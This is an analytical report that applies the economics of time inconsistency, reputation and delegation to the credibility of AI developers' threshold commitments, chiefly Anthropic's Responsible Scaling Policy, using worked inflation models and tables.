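# Time inconsistency, escape clauses and the credibility of AI developers' threshold commitments

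## What a threshold commitment is and why it may not be kept

On September 19, 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, meaning disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and listed safeguards for each. Its central promise was that if models improved faster than safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards caught up (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

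Anthropic promised to test for warning signs of dangerous capability every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It intended the tests to trigger somewhat before a model reached the level of capability that worried it. If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training while it worked out how dangerous the model was.

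By May 2025 the wording was softer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" whenever a model needed safeguards that the company could not supply at once. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the unilateral pause. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations, and argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones could set the pace.

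The 2023 pause was a *threshold commitment*, a developer's advance promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or delay development or release. Much of the literature calls these if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In the example, the developer should neither deploy nor even store the model until users cannot extract the advice and terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Anthropic made the first threshold commitment, and many developers followed. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve developers with published policies. Nine of the policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting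 development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That count predates Anthropic's rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer G42 as writing that if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, further development of the model's capabilities "must be paused".

### Terms

A *rule* is a course of action fixed in advance, which may depend on specified circumstances. Anthropic's 2023 testing schedule was a rule because it required the company to repeat its tests after a set increase in compute or a set number of months.

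*Discretion* means choosing what looks best at each moment, unbound by earlier announcements. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if needed. In April, according to its page of RSP updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. A discretionary pause may protect the public just as well as one that a rule requires, but outsiders could not have counted on it a month earlier and cannot say when it ought to end. The same problem affects a statement by Anthropic's chief executive,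 Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a conditional promise of a sort, but the condition is a change in the promiser's own beliefs.

An *escape clause* is a provision, written in advance, that allows someone to depart from a rule in stated circumstances and on stated terms. The 2023 RSP had one for "extreme emergency". If, say, a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible. A *competitor exception* is an escape clause triggered by what rival developers do. In Version 3.0, for example, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model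 "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

*Credibility* is the degree to which others expect the promiser to keep a promise and act on that expectation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with promises between rival states, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will hold. If Anthropic promises to delay a launch, another developer treats that promise as credible when it delays its own launch because it expects Anthropic to do the same. A developer can sincerely intend to keep a promise that others don't find credible.

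A *Ulysses contract* authorises others to override the later wishes of the person who makes it. The name comes from Homer's hero, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A patient with bipolar disorder might make such a contract while well, instructing her doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she then refuses. The 2023 RSP did not bind Anthropic in this way, because the company's own board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

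### What the promises are for

Developers hope for several things from a threshold commitment, and each depends on a different audience believing it.

One purpose of a threshold commitment is to drive safety work inside the company. Anthropic (2026), in its post announcing version 3.0, described the original RSP as "an internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launch. By the company's account, this worked. To meet its third safety level, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content, and it put that level's safeguards into effect in May 2025. For a commitment to work this way, employees must expect an unfinished safeguard to delay a launch, but the public's expectations hardly matter. Even if the promise later lapses, the classifiers still exist. Anthropic now hopes to get the same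 pressure from published goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". It is unclear whether people will work as hard towards a goal that cannot stop a launch.

Another purpose is to inform regulation. The Carnegie primer presents voluntary commitments as a way to prototype rules that governments might later enforce. This has partly happened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A legislator borrowing from a company's policy mostly needs clear terms that a company could meet, and a developer that later broke its commitments might still have supplied those terms. Credibility matters much more if the legislature decides not to act because it expects companies to restrain themselves.

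Of the purposes a threshold commitment serves, reassuring outsiders is the one that depends on credibility. The record so far gives outsiders reason for caution. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights. After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had given up on safety promises from any lab.

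### Three reasons for departing from a promise

A developer's promise reassures people as soon as it is made, but the burden of keeping it comes later, when a model reaches the threshold. By then the developer has already had much of the benefit. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A plan that is best for the planner when made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that the class will study, but once the students have studied, the teacher would rather cancel the exam to avoid the marking.

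A developer that departs from its promise for this kind of reason gives in to a **foreseeable temptation**. Lost revenue is the plainest case. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two, and it undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could not later have called the existence of a cost a surprise. It had thought about rivals too: a footnote rejected the idea that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would make such risk acceptable from its own. The *size* of the cost is much harder to predict. Amodei called the six-week delay of November 2026 "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when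 the market opened. (One morning's share price is a poor measure of what a delay costs, but it is not the reaction that a simple story about commercial pressure would predict.)

**New information** changes what the developer believes about facts that have not themselves changed. The usual example is a bad test. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test triggered and the company then found it overly conservative, the company would build new tests and amend the policy before training resumed. In October 2024, Anthropic revised a whole threshold for a similar reason. It had originally treated early signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It concluded that the abilities it had described did not warrant those safeguards, and demoted the threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing.

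**Changed circumstances** are changes in the world that alter what keeping the promise would achieve. The 2023 policy also allowed for these. A model that at first needed the stricter safeguards might later need fewer if defences against biological or cyber attack improved.

The boundaries are blurred, and a rival catching up is especially hard to classify. It is a change in the world, but also about the most predictable thing that can happen to a leading developer. The best test is probably what the promise assumed. If a developer promised to wait knowing that rivals would be close behind, it has met exactly the pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand. If it promised on the stated assumption that governments would by then be holding everyone to the same standard, and they are not, it has a better claim that circumstances have changed. This test only works if the developer wrote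 the assumption down at the time.

### How the reasons look from outside

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to get that guidance out of it. On May 1 its new model crosses the threshold. The release is planned for June 1, but the safeguards won't be ready until September. On May 28 the developer announces that after further analysis it has revised its biology threshold, that the model falls below the new one, and that the release will go ahead.

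Perhaps the company had signed large contracts for June, and managers kept sending the test back to the biology team until someone found a fault in it. Perhaps the biologists discovered that the test questions had leaked into the training data, a problem the Carnegie primer warns about, and the model was repeating answers it had already seen. Or perhaps a rival had released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the developer judged that holding its own back until September would not keep the knowledge from anyone.

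The public sees a crossed threshold, a revision and a launch on schedule, whichever of these is true. The timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Developers have little reason to re-examine a threshold until it threatens to delay a launch, so honest corrections will also tend to come then. People inside the company may not be sure of the reason either, since the biologists who found the leaked questions were searching at a time when everyone around them wanted them to find something.

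In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the extra days had let its teams draw out the model's abilities more thoroughly, and the new version of its policy lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This explanation is plausible, since hurried tests can miss capabilities, but a company that simply found quarterly testing a nuisance could have given the same one.

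Counting revisions does not settle the matter. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Commercial pressure would produce that pattern. But so would learning, if developers had written cautious rules before they had much evidence and then relaxed them as evidence came in. A second result is harder to explain by learning alone: the developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of the weakenings clearly, against 52% of the strengthenings. (A language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

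*Verification*, in which someone other than the promiser checks that the circumstances claimed to justify a departure exist, would help with part of this problem. In the invented case, an outside laboratory could search the training data for the leaked questions, and anyone could confirm that the rival's model was online. Neither check would show whether the developer would have gone ahead regardless. Sometimes there is no clear fact to check. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In the same month as the rewrite, it judged that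 Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

If the commitment had allowed no exceptions, the invented developer would have had to wait out the summer because of a faulty test. But a developer free to revise the threshold whenever its own analysis recommended it could have done so because of the June contracts and given biological reasons. The question is whether a commitment can be written to block departures driven by foreseeable temptation while still permitting those that new information or changed circumstances justify.

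## How a good plan stops being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker can pick the best available action at every moment and still leave everyone worse off than a fixed rule would have. The old argument for tying officials to rules was that they might be ignorant or untrustworthy, but the policymaker in this paper understands the economy, wants exactly what the public wants and thinks about the whole future.

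Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, because protecting them costs too much. Once the houses exist, though, dams and levees are worth building to save them. The government can announce in advance that it won't build any, and people would live elsewhere if they believed the announcement. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

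Suppose that living on the plain is worth 10 to the settlers, that levees cost taxpayers 30, and that floods would do 50 of damage to an unprotected town. An empty plain gives society 0, a protected town gives −20 and an unprotected town gives −40. Before anyone moves, the best policy is to refuse levees and keep the plain empty. After people have moved, the government can only choose between −20 and −40, so it builds the levees, even though no flood came early and no estimate turned out wrong.

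The problem doesn't require a conflict between groups, such as settlers and taxpayers on the flood plain. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households. It depends on the order in which the public and the government act. The Nobel committee's account, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), reduces the problem to two periods. The public acts in the first period, based on its forecast of what the government will do in the second. A government that can bind itself at the start takes into account how its promise will affect the public's behaviour, but one that chooses in the second period does not, because the public has already acted.

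Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, at each date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. In their two-period case, a consistent policy is also the best policy only if people's early decisions don't depend on the policy they expect, or if changes in those decisions don't affect social welfare. Similarly, if nobody acts on an AI developer's promise before the threshold is reached, time inconsistency isn't a problem, though there may be other problems.

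Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but few people would propose such a policy, because inventors would stop inventing. Governments have mostly solved this problem through law. They were less successful with energy in the 1970s. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were holding back investment in new oil because they expected price controls later.

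They proposed choosing among rules instead of actions, and said the reason for denying policymakers discretion was "not that they are stupid or evil". They wanted the rules to be simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker had departed from them, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". Congress, for example, could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

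However, a rule need not be rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule of "no flood relief, period" from one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. A numerical model helps show how much that difference matters and when a rigid rule is worse than no rule.

### Inflation, one step at a time

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, used Kydland and Prescott's inflation example to work out what a sensible public would expect. This report's version replaces their unemployment variable with output, gives equal weight to output and inflation, and adds a shock that the central bank sees before it acts but the public does not see when it forms its expectations.

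Output depends on surprise:

y = ȳ + (π − πᵉ) + e

Here y is output, ȳ its normal level, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected. The e at the end is a separate term for a shock, such as a bad or unusually good harvest, with mean zero and variance V. Employers and unions agree wages in advance, based on πᵉ. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms produce more. If inflation matches their expectation, output is normal apart from the shock.

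The central bank tries to minimise this loss:

½(y − ȳ − k)² + ½π²

So the bank wants zero inflation and output k above normal. It wants the extra output because Barro and Gordon suppose that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the level that would be best for society.

When the bank acts, wages are already in place, so it treats πᵉ as a fixed number. Substituting the first equation into the loss makes the output term ½(π − πᵉ + e − k)². A little more inflation changes that term at the rate (π − πᵉ + e − k) and changes the inflation term at the rate π. The bank stops where the two sum to zero, which gives:

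π = (πᵉ + k − e)/2

Let k be 2 and ignore the shock. If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is 1. But people can work this out, so they won't expect zero. If they expect 1, the bank chooses 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it chooses 1.75. The process settles only at 2, where the harm from slightly more surprise inflation would equal the benefit from the extra output.

The general answer follows from requiring that people be right on average. Since e averages zero, πᵉ has to equal (πᵉ + k)/2, and so πᵉ = k. Putting that back into the bank's choice gives:

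π = k − e/2

Output is then ȳ + e/2, which averages ȳ. The bank has accepted inflation of k every year for the sake of extra output, and on average it gets none. Neither the bank nor the public has made a mistake. The public is right to expect this inflation, given what the bank will do. As Barro and Gordon put it, "Zero inflation is not a reasonable expectation for individuals to hold." The bank is doing the best it can given that the public expects inflation.

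### What each policy costs

Now compare the average loss under three policies, keeping k at 2.

Under a **rigid rule** of zero inflation, people expect zero inflation and get it. The bank does not respond to shocks, so output is ȳ + e and the loss is ½(e − 2)². The cross term averages to zero, so the average of (e − 2)² is V + 4 and the expected loss is V/2 + 2.

Under discretion, inflation is 2 − e/2 and output misses its target by e/2 − 2. These have the same size, so the two halves of the loss add up to (2 − e/2)², which averages V/4 + 4.

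An **ideal rule** would respond to the shock, ignore the temptation and set π = −e/2. People expect zero inflation because the responses average zero, so output is ȳ + e/2. The bank has split each shock equally between output and inflation, which gives the smallest average loss when both carry the same weight. Adding a constant amount of inflation to the rule would raise the average loss, since people would expect it. The loss is ½(e/2 − 2)² + ½(e/2)², which averages V/4 + 2.

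| Variance of the shock (V) | Rigid rule | Discretion | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Discretion always produces a loss 2 higher than the ideal rule, however large or small the shocks are. The extra loss comes from being expected to give way. The rigid rule avoids it, but produces a loss V/4 higher than the ideal rule because it ignores shocks that deserve a response. The rigid rule therefore does better than discretion only while V is below 8, where the standard deviation of the shocks is about 2.8, or 1.4 times k.

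For any k, the dividing line is V = 2k². A strong temptation therefore justifies a good deal of rigidity. But when the temptation is weak and the world is volatile, an inflexible promise can be worse than no promise, even if everybody believes it.

Once people expect the bank to follow the ideal rule, with zero inflation on average, it can do better still by cheating. It would choose inflation of 1 − e/2, which would cut its expected loss from V/4 + 2 to V/4 + 1. The bank would gain this 1 if it could fool people once, but if people expect it to cheat, its expected loss is 2 higher than under the rule every time.

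### Whether anyone has to give in

Some economists thought this was too pessimistic about central bankers. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a bank need not behave in the discretionary way just because it has no means of binding itself. It can respond to booms and slumps without inflating on average. In the notation above, the bank can leave out k and set π = −e/2.

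Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, doubted that real central banks are tempted to push unemployment below its natural rate, because he had not found his colleagues eager to do so.

Blinder's point amounts to saying that k is zero. If so, the model gives zero average inflation under full discretion, and Barro and Gordon say as much in a footnote: a policymaker who regards the natural rate of unemployment as the right one produces no inflationary bias. So Blinder's colleagues are not a counterexample to the model. They are closer to a cure for the problem, provided that the public can tell who they are and that the next government appoints more of them. (Choosing officials for their preferences is a form of delegation, which has difficulties of its own.)

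McCallum's objection is harder to answer, because McCallum accepts that the temptation exists. The trouble is that people may not believe the bank will resist it. Suppose that people expect inflation of 2, there is no shock, and the bank delivers zero. Output falls 2 below normal, which is 4 below the bank's target, and the loss is 8. If the bank had given in, the loss would have been 4. A bank can choose to behave well, but until people believe that it will, doing so produces a larger loss than giving in. The bank needs either to be patient or to give people a reason to believe it sooner.

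McCallum (2010) notes in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* that looser policy raises output and employment within two or three months, while upward pressure on inflation takes a year or two to appear. Looser policy is therefore more tempting to a policymaker with a shorter horizon. McCallum thought this temptation could be resisted, and he recommended a central bank that has considerable protection from day-to-day politics and follows a rule through every phase of the business cycle.

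The historical evidence partly supports both sides. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s without first acquiring a new legal constraint, which is consistent with McCallum's argument. But it did so through a severe recession, roughly as one would expect when a central bank changes course before the public believes it. A Cato Institute article notes that the Fed's governors had 14-year terms, intended to let them take a longer view, but concludes from much of the postwar record that such protections were too weak. Many countries reformed their central banks from the early 1990s. The Nobel committee traces those reforms to research that Kydland and Prescott began, and says the reforms were arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed.

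The objection shows that a policymaker with discretion doesn't have to give in, but it is much less useful to an outsider who has to decide today whether this particular policymaker will.

### Reading the model for an AI developer

Here π is how far a developer proceeds past a threshold without the safeguards it promised, with zero meaning that it keeps the promise. πᵉ is how far outsiders expected it to proceed. The term ½π² is the harm from proceeding, which grows faster than π.

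The shock e covers both new information and changed circumstances. A negative e increases the drawbacks of waiting or reduces its benefits, so the ideal rule allows some departure. The foreseeable temptation, k, is the developer's wish for a stronger position than it gets when outsiders have predicted its behaviour correctly.

The gain from surprise, π − πᵉ, is the least obvious part of the translation. It exists because several groups make decisions based on the promise before the developer has to keep it.

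The closest audience for a company's threshold commitment is its own staff. A safety researcher might take a job because she expects the company to hold back a dangerous model, and engineers might hurry to finish a safeguard for the same reason. When a model reaches the threshold, the company already has their work and can launch without the one safeguard that isn't ready. If staff had expected this, some would have worked elsewhere, and others would have planned to finish the safeguard after the launch.

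Regulators respond more slowly. A legislature that has left AI to the developers may take years to return to it, and a developer that breaks its promise in the meantime gains a period without rules that it would not otherwise have had. If legislators expect the developer to break its promise, they have reason to act earlier, and perhaps more bluntly than they would with an industry they trusted. That would certainly harm the developer, whether or not it harmed the public.

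If a rival slows down because it expects the leader to pause, the leader gains ground by going ahead instead. But a rival that expects the leader to go ahead never slows down, so going ahead only keeps the leader where it was. This second case is the closest match to the inflation result, because both companies take on the extra risk and neither gains ground on the other.

The flood plain problem also arises with a developer's customers. Suppose a developer promises to withdraw any model that turns out to be dangerous. A hospital that believes the promise keeps a second supplier. But if the hospital doubts it, it builds its records system around the model, as do thousands of other businesses, and by the time the danger appears, withdrawal would do so much damage that the developer leaves the model running. Developers also promise less about withdrawing models than about developing them. *Evaluating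 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

After Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders expected the company to make some effort but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". This is one well-informed blogger's impression, not a survey, but it gives some sign of what happens to πᵉ, the expectation on which people base their plans, when a developer loosens a promise.

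It also suggests a problem for a developer that fully intends to pause. In the inflation model, keeping a promise that nobody believes produces a loss of 8, compared with 4 for breaking it. Similarly, a developer that paused when nobody expected it to would lose months of sales, while its rivals carried on and legislators drafted the same laws as they would have otherwise.

A developer could partly adopt Blinder's answer by appointing people who feel no temptation. But a central banker's salary does not depend on growth, while a developer has investors who paid for growth and needs growth to meet its payroll, so replacing the chief executive would leave most of k in place.

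### Where the comparison strains

The central bank in the model has the same loss function as society, so its only problem is time inconsistency. A developer also has a conflict of interest, because it collects the revenue from a risky release while other people bear much of the risk. Some of that revenue does not depend on surprise, since customers will pay for a better model even if everyone predicted its release.

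To add this to the model, let the developer gain g for each unit of π, regardless of what anyone expected. Under discretion, its average departure becomes k + g. If it could bind itself perfectly, it would choose a rule with an average departure of g. A perfectly credible commitment therefore removes k but leaves g unchanged. A developer could keep every promise and still promise too little, and greater credibility would not fix that. Reducing g takes liability, taxes or regulation.

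AI developers also make fewer decisions about thresholds than central banks make about interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and if it sets rates badly in March it can correct them in June. Under its original policy, Anthropic put a higher level of safeguards into effect once, in May 2025. Averages such as V/4 + 4 are useful to an institution that will face hundreds of shocks, but less useful when there may be only four or five decisions in all and one of them could be the last that matters. Nobody has the data to estimate V for AI thresholds, so nobody can say whether it is above or below 8.

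The squared loss also understates the harm of mistakes that can't be undone. It treats inflation above the target as exactly as bad as inflation equally far below it, and one year's error doesn't carry over to the next. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back, while one that delays needlessly for three months loses only that time and perhaps its lead. This asymmetry favours rules over discretion more than the table does, at least where the mistakes made under rules are delays and those made under discretion are releases. It favours rules less if the delay lets a more careless company take the lead.

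That possibility has no counterpart in monetary policy, because a central bank has no rivals. The bank in the model faces many small households and firms, none of which thinks it can influence policy. A leading developer, by contrast, has a few rivals that watch it closely and have their own plans. The size of k then depends on what those rivals do, which depends on what they expect the leader to do.

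*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race of this kind between two firms. Each chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to full speed. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and both firms want to avoid a disaster. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above a safety threshold and race if they are well above it.

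In the two-firm game, a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, so restraint does not always require a binding promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. The game suggests that this is too strong as a general rule. But the firms in the game stop holding back when capabilities are furthest ahead of safety, which is when the public would most want restraint. Their choices also depend on how capable each firm is, and real developers know only roughly how capable their rivals are.

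The most awkward difference may be that AI has no agreed measure like the inflation rate. A government statistical office publishes that rate, so a central bank that promised 2% and delivered 6% can't argue that it delivered 2%. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules for this reason. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 either that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. It is hard to write a rule for cases where the developer is uncertain whether a threshold has been crossed.

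Developers define danger against different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's criterion for stopping is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threatening scenario, which measures the model against what is already available. Under that criterion, a rival's release can bring an unchanged model back below the threshold. Amazon's thresholds refer to the potential for significant harm to the public. The same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's, even if both companies applied their policies honestly.

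This matters most for the ideal rule, because outsiders can check that rule only if they can see e. Suppose only the central bank could observe the shocks. Under the rule it should set −e/2, but it would prefer to set 1 − e/2. If it reported a shock 2 points worse than the real one, its preferred policy would look exactly like following the rule. The public would realize this and go back to expecting inflation. In monetary policy, much of e is public, since anyone can look up the price of oil. But an AI developer's e is often the result of a test it designed and ran itself, on a model that nobody outside has used.

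## Reputation, delegation and penalties as substitutes for binding

A central bank that breaks a promise gains once, but afterwards people no longer believe it. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) asked when the threat of losing credibility is enough to make the bank keep its promises without a law requiring it to.

### Trust as something to lose

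In the inflation example, with k at 2 and no shocks, cheating gains the bank 1 once, and being expected to cheat costs it 2 in every period until people trust it again. Let δ (delta) measure how much the bank cares today about a loss one period from now, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a loss today). If the distrust lasts one period, the bank keeps its promise when

1 < 2δ

so δ must be above ½. If trust never returns, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), and any δ above ⅓ is enough.

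A bank with a δ of only ¼ cannot make people believe in zero inflation under the milder punishment, but it can make them believe a promise of ⅔. Breaking that promise would gain it 4/9 now and lose it 16/9 in the period of distrust that follows. The bank values that later loss at 4/9 today, which is just enough to offset the gain. In Barro and Gordon's own example, too, the inflation that reputation can support lies between the ideal rule and discretion, and moves towards discretion as the bank discounts the future more heavily. An impatient promiser may therefore do better with a less ambitious promise that people believe.

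The size of the temptation cancels out of these conditions when every period is alike, because a larger k raises the gain from cheating and the loss from distrust in the same proportion. It matters a great deal when one decision differs from the rest. If k doubles to 4 for a single period, the bank gains 4 by cheating but still loses only 2 in each later period of distrust. One period of distrust then can't deter cheating, however patient the bank is, and permanent distrust deters it only if δ is above ⅔.

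The mechanism also works only if the bank expects to make further decisions. If everyone knows that the tenth decision is the last, the bank will cheat in the tenth, since it will have no further use for people's trust. People expect this, so good behaviour in the ninth gains the bank nothing, and it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

David Backus and John Driffill offered a way out in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), by supposing that people don't know what kind of bank they face. Say that two decisions remain, and that people think it equally likely that the bank is steadfast, and will deliver zero inflation whatever happens, or tempted, with a k of 2. In the last round a tempted bank will give in, so people hedge and expect ⅔. If it has behaved until then, its loss in that round is about 1.8. If it has already cheated, people know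 what it is, expect 2, and leave it with a loss of 4. Keeping up the disguise is worth about 2.2 in the last round, against the 1 it could gain by cheating in the first. A tempted bank with a δ above about 0.45 therefore behaves perfectly in the first round and breaks its promise in the second. (If people had put the chance of a steadfast bank at one in ten, the disguise would have been worth only about 0.7, too little to guarantee even that.)

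A developer's record of keeping its commitments before the stakes rose is weak evidence that it will keep them afterwards. Anthropic gave up something to put its third level of safeguards in place, but it did not have to stop work. A steadfast developer would have adopted those safeguards, and so would a tempted one that expected a bigger decision later.

Reputation is weakest when a developer expects one decision to matter far more than the ones after it. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's share-listing documents, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the company's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and the company claims that it will lose to rivals without it. This is one reader's summary of a long legal filing, but a company that did believe this would expect such a decision, and might doubt that later ones would matter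 at all.

Money also affects δ. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A company with such large bills can't easily wait for the benefits of a good reputation. But Anthropic estimates that it will net about $117 billion from its November listing and the accompanying private share sale, enough to cover more than a year and a half of payments at that rate. The listing may therefore have made the company more patient, at least for a while.

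Staff are the people best placed to notice a broken promise and withdraw their trust. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July 2026, Anthropic shares the complete text of its Risk Reports, its regular published assessments of what its models could do, with at least 200 employees. Before July it promised the complete text to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now get a lightly redacted version. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly account of those reports. Some employees seem to have taken the RSP very seriously. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, relays a longtime critic's account that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast".

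Staff can punish a company by threatening to leave. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way (Fortune, 2026). The employees were supporting the executive against the directors who had tried to restrain him. Employees who hold shares lose money in a long pause, so we should not assume that they will enforce one.

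Customers are a weaker check. A bank that uses a model to write software suffers if the model is unreliable, but hardly suffers if the developer released it without the promised protection against bioweapons misuse, since the harm would fall on strangers. The wider public does care about such harm. GovAI argued that Anthropic's original pause promise made an unsafe release riskier for the company, because it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. It also pointed out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The public therefore can't check the company's compliance as easily as it can check the inflation rate in Barro and Gordon's model.

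### Giving the decision to someone stricter

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the model used here, the banker multiplies the inflation term in the loss by λ (lambda). Average inflation falls from k to k/λ. The banker also responds less to shocks, changing inflation by e/(1 + λ) instead of e/2, so output absorbs more of each shock. The losses below are society's, calculated with its own equal weights and k = 2.

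| Banker's weight on inflation (λ) | Average inflation | Society's loss if V = 8 | Society's loss if V = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

A moderately strict banker helps a lot. An extremely strict one nearly eliminates inflation, but in the more volatile economy society would have been better off with a banker who shared its preferences. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

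The arrangement works only if the government cannot easily replace the banker. Once employers and unions have agreed on wages, the government would prefer looser policy, and therefore a different banker. If it can replace the banker immediately, people will expect it to, and the appointment will achieve nothing.

Considerable evidence links independent central banks to low inflation, but it is harder to show that they cause it. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared sixteen industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Spain, New Zealand and Italy, whose central banks were among the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to the level or variability of growth or unemployment, which is a better result than Rogoff's theory predicts.

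Adam Posen objected that central bank independence and low inflation might have the same cause. Where the financial industry dislikes inflation and is politically strong, it pushes for an independent central bank and also defends tight policy when it hurts. After Posen added a measure of this opposition to the comparison, legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation. If he is right, a country that copies Germany's central bank law but lacks similar political opposition to inflation will not get inflation as low as Germany's.

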